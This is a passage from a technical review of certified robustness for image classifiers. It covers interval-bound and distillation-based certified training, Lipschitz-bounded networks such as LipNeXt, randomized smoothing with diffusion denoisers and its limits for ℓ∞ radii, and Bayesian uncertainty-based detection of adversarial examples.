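|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: margin at x = 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial: lowest margin an attack finds | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Certified: interval bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Here the attack finds the true minimum. On a deep network the attack may miss the minimum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound.

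The two-ReLU example shows one way in which certified training lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs. If the ReLUs have adjustable positive weights a and b, the margin is 1.5 − a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(−x). Its true minimum is 1.5 − max(a, b), but the interval bound is 1.5 − a − b. Training on the interval bound therefore lowers both weights, including the smaller one, which has no effect on the true minimum. If b falls to zero while a stays at 1, the interval bound is 0.5, which equals the true minimum. The network is then easier to certify, but it no longer responds to negative inputs, and it may need that response to classify other images.

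### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results in practice, even though tighter bounds should reduce this drawback by penalising the network less for errors in the bound. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness on a normally trained network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

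| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN at the output, intervals elsewhere | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The paradox evidently comes from gradient descent failing to find the best weights, not from the bounds themselves. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many inputs. hBox is always tighter than intervals, but training with it still gave the worse network.

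One cause is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For example, if a pre-activation z ranges from −1 to u and a training step moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, CROWN's usual rule switches the lower line from 0 to z. The lower bound on the ReLU then drops from 0 to −1, although its true minimum is 0 throughout. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. Jovanović and colleagues found such discontinuities in CROWN, its hybrid with intervals, and hBox. Interval bounds do not jump, because the ends of each range move continuously with the weights.

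The other cause they identified is sensitivity, meaning that the loss can curve so sharply that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of even a modest step. This happens because the slopes of the relaxation lines depend on the weights of earlier layers, and substitution through the network multiplies these slopes together. DeepZ's bound has no jumps, so on this account its poor result comes from sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but improving one property often harmed another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tight bounds without the jumps.

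### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Most recent methods still train with interval bounds but reduce their influence on the loss. The training loss does not have to be a valid bound, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the full perturbation set after training, and only its proofs count towards certified accuracy.

One method, SABR, computes interval bounds only on a small box around an adversarial example. In the one-input example, an attack might find x = 1, and the box might cover [0.6, 1]. The second ReLU is then zero throughout, and the interval bound is 0.5, the true minimum. TAPS divides the network instead, using interval bounds for the first part and attacks for the second. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

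loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss

With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.52, much closer to the adversarial value of 0.47 than to the interval value of 0.97. Even a small α can greatly affect certification. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply once the interval loss had too little weight to keep the bounds tight.

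AD-CERT, the method proposed by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained, and the student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the distillation loss is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, that margin is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, and thus easier to combine with interval bounds.

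*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) introduced a related method, CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. CC-Dist's published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 64.6%, against 65.1% for AD-CERT. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it reached 59.8%, though they acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap. Since the choice of teacher and settings can change the result this much, a lead of half a point does not show that one method is better.

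### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-bounded networks need no separate verifier. Their designers limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer and the ℓ2 norm, the largest stretch is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A ReLU never increases distances. Stretches multiply from layer to layer, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L.

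In the one-input example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer subtracts both ReLU outputs from 1.5. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is L = 2. The margin at x = 0 is 1.5, which certifies a radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75. The true radius is 1.5, because 1.5 − |x| stays positive until x reaches 1.5 or −1.5. The product is too large because the two layers never reach their maximum stretch together. The first layer maps every change in x to a multiple of (1, −1), while the last layer stretches by √2 only along (1, 1).

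The same function has an exact certificate if the network uses the absolute value as its activation. The network then computes 1.5 − |x| directly, each layer has norm 1, and the certified radius is 1.5. This is partly why designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks often avoid plain ReLUs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies the absolute value to some of the values in each layer and leaves the others unchanged.

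The example divides by L because the margin is the network's only output. A network with one score per class needs an additional constant, for which Brau and colleagues give the general formula:

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p specifies the norm for both inputs and scores, and L must be a Lipschitz constant in that norm. The formula's constant factor is 2 for ℓ∞, because the top score can fall by L times the input change while a rival rises by the same amount. The factor is √2 for ℓ2, where L times the input change limits the Euclidean length of the two score changes taken together, and 1 for ℓ1, where it limits the sum of their sizes.

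Certifying a Lipschitz-bounded network takes little computation because the bound L is the same for every input. The designer fixes or computes L once, and a single forward pass then gives the scores and therefore the radius, so the network can provide a certificate with every prediction in deployment. By contrast, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes complete verification of interval-trained networks on a cluster with four H100 graphics processors per node.

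### Keeping the bound tight

Almost any ordinary network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the product of its layer norms is usually far too large to be a useful bound. The network's margin doesn't indicate how robust it is either. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which ResNet-56, a standard network, has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of 0.24 on the same image.

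Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm limits every layer to a stretch of 1. However, this can shrink changes in other directions and waste much of the margin. Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste because they preserve all distances, as a rotation does. Brau and colleagues, in their review of ten years of work on these networks, group the construction methods by where they impose the limit:

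- A penalty in the loss pushes the weights towards orthogonality. It is simple, but the result is only approximately orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict.
- A parameterisation computes each weight matrix from unconstrained numbers by a formula that always gives a valid matrix. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal.
- Manifold optimisation moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices during training. LipNeXt uses this approach.

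*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports only limited training overhead for parameterised networks. Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing time, architecture and the intended radius.

A small L helps only if the margins are large enough. To certify an ℓ2 radius of ε, a network needs a margin above √2·L·ε, and training can penalise every example with a smaller margin. GloRo adds an abstain class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. This class has the highest score exactly when the network's prediction cannot be certified at ε, so ordinary training on correct labels also increases certified accuracy.

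Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights they apply to the input partly depend on that input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows other features of transformer design but mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways, which preserves distances exactly.

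Programming errors and rounding can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-workers found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way of computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on controlling numerical error.

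### Adapting a certified network to medical images

Medical data sets are often too small to train a Lipschitz-bounded network from scratch, and ordinary fine-tuning can raise the Lipschitz constant of an existing one. Business News This Week's *EigenOrbit and Trieste dermatologists use quantum-inspired circuits*, a company press release, describes small added layers, called adapters, that can be trained without raising it. Each adapter's gates rotate pairs of values by trainable angles. Rotations preserve distances, so the network keeps its original Lipschitz bound as the angles change. A layer with 2,048 values needs 11,264 angles, compared with about 4.2 million weights for a full matrix.

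The researchers started from BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They adapted it to diagnose hair loss from magnified scalp images of 143 patients. A separate task used images from 57 patients to assess the activity of alopecia areata, an autoimmune form of hair loss. The release gives these results for diagnosis, at what are ℓ2 radii in BRONet's standard certificate:

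| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA (small trainable additions to fixed weights) | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

The adapter's clean accuracy is only 2.1 points lower than that of full fine-tuning, and no attack succeeded within a certified radius. But the figures come from the company, which doesn't say how many test images it used. It lists patient-level validation as future work, so images of the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, which could inflate every accuracy in the table.

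The release also cites slight rotations and recompression as reasons for certification, but the certified radii are too small to cover most such changes. Changing 1,297 of an image's values by one brightness step each exceeds an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and a photograph can easily contain more than 100,000 values.

### Certified accuracies and their price

The table gives leading deterministic results from 2025 and 2026. It also includes SortNet, an older Lipschitz-bounded network for the ℓ∞ norm, because it still leads at its radius.

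| Data set | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% |
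| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet, with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ℓ2 results look better partly because the perturbation sets differ. An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 2/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 each, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255. An ℓ2 attacker limited to 36/255 can change a single value by 36/255, but can change all of them equally by only about 0.65/255 each.

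For ℓ∞, comparing AD-CERT's students with their adversarially trained teachers gives one measure of how much clean accuracy is lost by making a network easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, the student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. The loss is 6.7 points on TinyImageNet and under one point on MNIST. These figures exclude any accuracy the teachers had already lost through adversarial training.

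Certified training now sacrifices less accuracy at small ℓ∞ radii than it used to. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with interval bounds alone gives 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy, and AD-CERT improves both by at least nine points. On TinyImageNet, the interval-trained network reaches only 26.8% clean and 19.8% certified accuracy. Progress has been much slower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where clean accuracy rose from 48.5% to 53.7% but certified accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.8%.

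Lipschitz-bounded networks have also improved. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a 2021 network reached 74.6% clean and 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. LipNeXt reaches 85.0% and 73.2% without extra data. With images from a generative model and 512 million parameters, it reaches its record of 92.7% and 81.7%. Generated images alone raised BRONet's clean accuracy from 81.6% to 87.2%, so architecture explains only part of the progress. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so equal gains would require ever larger amounts of additional data.

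Networks built for certification still have much lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers on ImageNet. Ordinary classifiers exceed 80%, while LipNeXt reaches 57.0% with up to two billion parameters, and the version trained for a radius of 1 reaches only 41.0%.

Theory does not show that certifiable networks have to be this inaccurate. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Similar theorems show that some single-output 1-Lipschitz architectures can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. These results establish that suitable networks exist, but not how large they must be or whether gradient descent can find them.

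## How does randomized smoothing certify large networks?

The methods described so far all depend on a network's internal structure, and their bounds become too loose or require too much computation as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and outputs the class predicted most often. A theorem then converts that class's share of the predictions into a certified radius, whatever the network's size or architecture.

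Lecuyer and co-workers introduced smoothing as a certified defence and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but their guarantee gave a smaller radius than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a larger radius and showed that it is the largest that vote shares alone can justify.

### From vote shares to a radius

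Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every number in the input. The smoothed classifier g outputs the most likely vote:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Suppose that class A wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then g predicts A at every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than R from x, where

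R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The runner-up's share cannot exceed 1 − p_A, and using this value for p_B gives a simpler formula that is always valid:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A of at least 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.64.

### Why the guarantee holds for any network

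When an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, this only shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change. The proof has to find the largest possible change in the votes.

All that the certifier knows about f is that the inputs it labels A make up a share p_A of the first cloud. In the worst case, these inputs make up as little of the second cloud as possible. The density of the second cloud at a point u, divided by that of the first, is

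exp( δ · (u − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio grows as u moves in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and labels as A everything on the side away from the attacker's shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, proves that no other region with the same share of the first cloud has a smaller share of the second. For this worst network, the share of votes for A after the shift is

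Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the simplified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, class A keeps at least 75% of the votes after a shift of 0.3 and at least 61% after a shift of 0.5. At 0.64, its guaranteed share falls to 50%.

Equivalently, the function Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Smoothing therefore limits how fast the vote can change, and it does so without restricting any of the network's layers. The base classifier may even be an ensemble or give random answers, but the proof requires Gaussian noise on the input, so randomness inside the network cannot replace it.

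The two-class linear classifier from the first section shows that the formula can be exact. At x = (2, 1), class A leads class B by 3.5, and the weight difference has an ℓ2 norm of 5. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives this lead a standard deviation of 2.5, so p_A = Φ(3.5/2.5) = Φ(1.4) ≈ 0.92. The certified radius is 0.5 · 1.4 = 0.7, which equals the true radius. Doubling σ lowers p_A to 0.76 and leaves the radius at 0.7. For other networks the radius is usually conservative, because the formula assumes the worst possible decision boundary.

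### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps, with these default settings:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
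4. If the bound exceeds 0.5, return the candidate and the radius σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh samples matter because a class may have won the first round partly by luck. Counting the same votes again would then overstate its share.

If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), because any smaller p_A would give a unanimous vote a probability below α. This bound is below 1 for any finite n, so the sample size limits the radius, as the following calculations for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 show.

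| Noisy copies | Lower bound if all agree | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

When 10% of the votes go to other classes, a few thousand samples give nearly the full radius of 0.64. Larger samples help mainly when the vote is almost unanimous, and even then the radius grows slowly. Reaching a radius of 2.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes.

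The simplified formula also ignores how the other votes are split, so its radius is smaller than necessary when they are spread over many classes. Suppose A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%. With σ = 0.5, the simplified formula gives a radius of 0.13, while the full formula gives 0.47. If A had only 45%, the procedure would abstain, although the full formula would still certify a radius of 0.38. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) found that an older bound, thought to be weaker, gives a larger radius than the simplified formula in such cases. The paper recommends computing several bounds for each input and keeping the largest.

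### What can fail with probability α

The confidence bound on p_A at the single input x is the only probabilistic part of the certificate. If the bound is correct, the theorem covers the whole ball, so the guarantee is uniform in the sense of the first section. The certifier does not have to sample at any other input.

The failure probability α applies separately to each certified input, so certifying 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues, who developed the deterministic LipNeXt, argue that even this rate is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. By the same formulas, however, reducing α a hundredfold to 0.00001 takes only about 67% more samples for the same radius if the vote is unanimous, and roughly twice as many if 90% agree.

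The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f, so an adversarial example for f may exist well inside the radius. In practice, g cannot be run exactly because its output depends on exact probabilities. In deployment, a second procedure runs f on a smaller number of noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction if its lead is statistically clear, and otherwise abstains. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

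An attacker can exploit this abstention. In the example with p_A = 0.9, a shift of 0.6 is inside the certified radius of 0.64 but may leave class A with only 53% of the votes. 100 noisy copies would usually be too few to establish that A leads, so the procedure would abstain. The attacker could often prevent an answer this way, but could not cause a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues point out that a smaller radius that guarantees a clear majority would avoid this. On unaltered ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, their procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

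### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed p_A, the certified radius R grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also makes inputs harder to classify, which lowers p_A. In the one-input example from earlier sections, with margin 1.5 − |x|, the true radius at x = 0 is 1.5. With exact vote shares, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.47 at σ = 0.25, 1.39 at σ = 0.5 and 1.11 at σ = 1. With 100,000 samples, smoothing can certify at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so σ = 0.5 gives the largest certified radius of the three. At σ = 3, 38% of the noisy copies have a positive margin, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies x = 0.

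As the last case illustrates, noise can shrink or remove the region that belongs to a class, and narrow regions are affected most. *Trust, But Verify*, a survey by Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), describes work by Mohapatra and co-workers showing that this shrinkage lowers accuracy for some classes more than others, and that training on noisy data does not fully correct it.

The noise level σ can't be chosen separately for each input, because the proof compares two clouds of the same shape. If x and x' received different amounts of noise, the formula would no longer apply. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead lets the processing of an input depend on earlier noisy views of it. Its guarantee adds up the effect of all the steps using differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much a change in the input can affect the distribution of the output.

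The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.9. An ordinary network, trained without such noise, classifies the noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Later methods added adversarial training or trained directly for a larger certified radius.

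### Removing the noise before classifying

Salman and co-workers developed denoised smoothing, which works with ordinary classifiers. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that removes noise, and then through the classifier. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. If the denoiser works badly, the radius shrinks but remains valid.

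Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. During training, the model sees images scaled by √a with added noise of variance 1 − a, for many values of a between 0 and 1. Dividing such a noisy image by √a gives the original image plus noise of variance (1 − a)/a. Smoothing uses the step at which this variance equals σ². On the model's brightness scale, σ = 0.5 corresponds to a = 0.8.

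The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step. The usual many-step process produces sharper images, but it adds noise at every step and can add details that belong to another class. Single-step estimates are blurrier but closer to the original, and ordinary classifiers label them more accurately. Many steps can help if they add no randomness. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, a deterministic 18-step method raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, although it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

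Training on many noise levels also makes diffusion models better denoisers. When Carlini and colleagues trained a model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and used it to denoise CIFAR-10 images at that noise level, a standard classifier labelled 60.1% of them correctly. The classifier labelled 72.3% correctly when the model was trained on the full range of noise levels.

### Results on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. The table compares their certified accuracy with earlier and later results. The second row shows the best result at each radius from several earlier methods.

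| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best results before diffusion denoising | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

No single classifier achieves all the results in a row, because researchers report the best noise level for each radius. At σ = 0.25, the system of Carlini and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 82.8% and a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, but it certified nothing at radius 1. At σ = 1, it certified 13.1% at radius 3, but clean accuracy fell to 60.0% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 50.0%.

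The large gain at small radii disappears at 1.5, and at radius 3 the method does much worse than the best earlier one. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model starts to add false content when the noise is heavy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed this by searching for noise that caused the classifier to make errors after denoising, then fine-tuning the classifier on the resulting images. In their own comparison, fine-tuning on images with random noise certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3, while their method certified 74% and 29%.

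Those figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Its lead over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images could easily be chance. The 18-point lead at radius 1.5 is too large to explain by chance, though the two systems also used different classifiers.

Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than deterministic methods at the same radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the deterministic LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, while the smoothed system of 2022 certifies 54.3% with a clean accuracy of 77.1%. Some of the difference arises because that system's classifier was trained on additional images. A radius of 1 is still small, allowing an attacker to change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each, or every value by about two-thirds of a step.

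### The cost per input

A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies an input with one forward pass, whereas smoothing typically takes 10,000 to 100,000, according to a tutorial by Delattre and Cao (2025), *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images at that speed would take 64 days, so researchers usually test on a few hundred. A diffusion model makes every pass slower. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies would take about two minutes.

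Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image to classify it in 0.15 seconds, with 65% accuracy across images. A service could therefore classify every input quickly and certify only selected ones.

Another way to save time is to adjust the number of samples to the input. Kumari and colleagues describe a method that first estimates p_A roughly from a small sample, then works out how much a given number of further samples would increase the certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a formula derived by treating the network as linear near the input. The certificates are sound only if the method also accounts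 for the error of this approximation, because a linear approximation is not a bound.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks are harder in high dimension

An ℓ∞ attacker can change each of the input's d values by up to ε, moving the input an ℓ2 distance of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, this conversion works well for small changes. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the same certificates cover at least 65.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. AD-CERT, the leading deterministic method at that radius, certifies 65.1%. The smoothed system's clean accuracy is also much higher (91.2% against 79.2%), though its classifier was trained on a larger data set. A version that used only CIFAR-10 images still certified 63.8%, with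 a clean accuracy of 85.9%.

On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The same work certified at most 36.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller ℓ2 radius of 1, so it cannot match SortNet's 40.4% at 8/255. On ImageNet, the required ℓ2 radius is 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

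Replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution does not solve the problem if the noise is still independent and identically distributed across the d input values. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a fixed σ and fixed vote shares, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Their proof uses a base classifier whose output depends only on the sum of the values. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by εd, which equals that standard deviation when ε reaches σ/√d.

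*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to every noise distribution. To guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the input values. Certifying in ℓ2 and dividing by √d is therefore close to the best smoothing can do.

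Higher resolution need not reduce the certified ℓ∞ radius, because it also lets the network tolerate more noise. If every pixel of an image becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels, averaging each block halves the noise. The smoothed classifier can then use twice the σ with the same vote shares, which doubles the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This calculation is only approximate for real photographs, which gain some new detail at higher resolution.

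The proofs also assume that the certifier has only the network's vote shares under one kind of noise, so they don't show that a particular smoothed network is vulnerable beyond the certified radius. Kumari and colleagues describe several attempts to use more information. One of them, double sampling, also measures the vote under a second, truncated noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case networks. It can provably certify ℓ2 radii that grow with √d, which would remove the dependence on dimension for ℓ∞. Kumari and colleagues knew of no other major breakthrough on the problem in 2023.

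## Do uncertainty-based defences withstand attacks aimed at them?

Uncertainty-based defences assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the tiny part of the space of possible pixel values that natural images fill. The members of an ensemble tend to agree near this manifold because they were all trained on examples there, but nothing in their training makes them agree elsewhere. If an attack pushes an image off the manifold, the members should disagree, and the system can abstain. The same reasoning applies to dropout passes and to weights drawn from a Bayesian network.

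*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) argues that mutual information should detect adversarial examples better than predictive entropy, which is also high for harmless but ambiguous images, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. But mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Attacks usually make a wrong class as likely as possible, which also lowers the entropy, and when the entropy is near zero, the mutual information must be too. The defence therefore works only if the model cannot become confident off the data manifold.

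### Conditions under which a Bayesian model has no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They considered a continuous two-class Bayesian model and counted an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it with high confidence, for instance a probability above 0.9. The theorem has two main conditions:

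1. The model gives every training example its correct label with certainty. Its architecture is also invariant to every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of an image, so it treats all transformed copies as if they were training examples too.
2. Around each of these examples there is a ball in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds the entropy of a 90/10 prediction, which is 0.47 bits.

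The proof has two cases. Inside a ball, the model confidently predicts the label of the example at the centre. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits and the predictive entropy is at least as large, so neither class can reach a probability of 0.9. The model therefore never confidently misclassifies an input.

Without the first condition, a model could satisfy the second by rejecting almost every input. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a data set of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A rotation-invariant model needs only one training example from each sphere to classify every other point on the spheres. Without the invariance, an ideal Bayesian model would avoid errors on the spheres but would reject most points it had not seen.

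The theorem does not provide a certified radius. The balls exist because the model is continuous, but they may be too small to be useful, and an attacker who moves an input outside them can still force the system to abstain. Gal and Smith do not claim that any real network meets the conditions. Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label of a photograph, although low test error suggests that networks learn many of them. Gal and Smith regard the second condition as the main obstacle, because practical approximations to Bayesian inference do not increase uncertainty fast enough as inputs move away from the data.

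Infinitely wide networks gave some reason to expect that the second condition could hold. A Bayesian network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as its width grows without limit. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process can increase with distance from the training data. How fast it increases depends on the kernel, the formula that relates the function's values at different inputs, so infinite width alone does not guarantee the condition. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) credits Grosse and co-workers with first showing that Bayesian detection of adversarial examples is vulnerable, and the model in that case was a Gaussian process.

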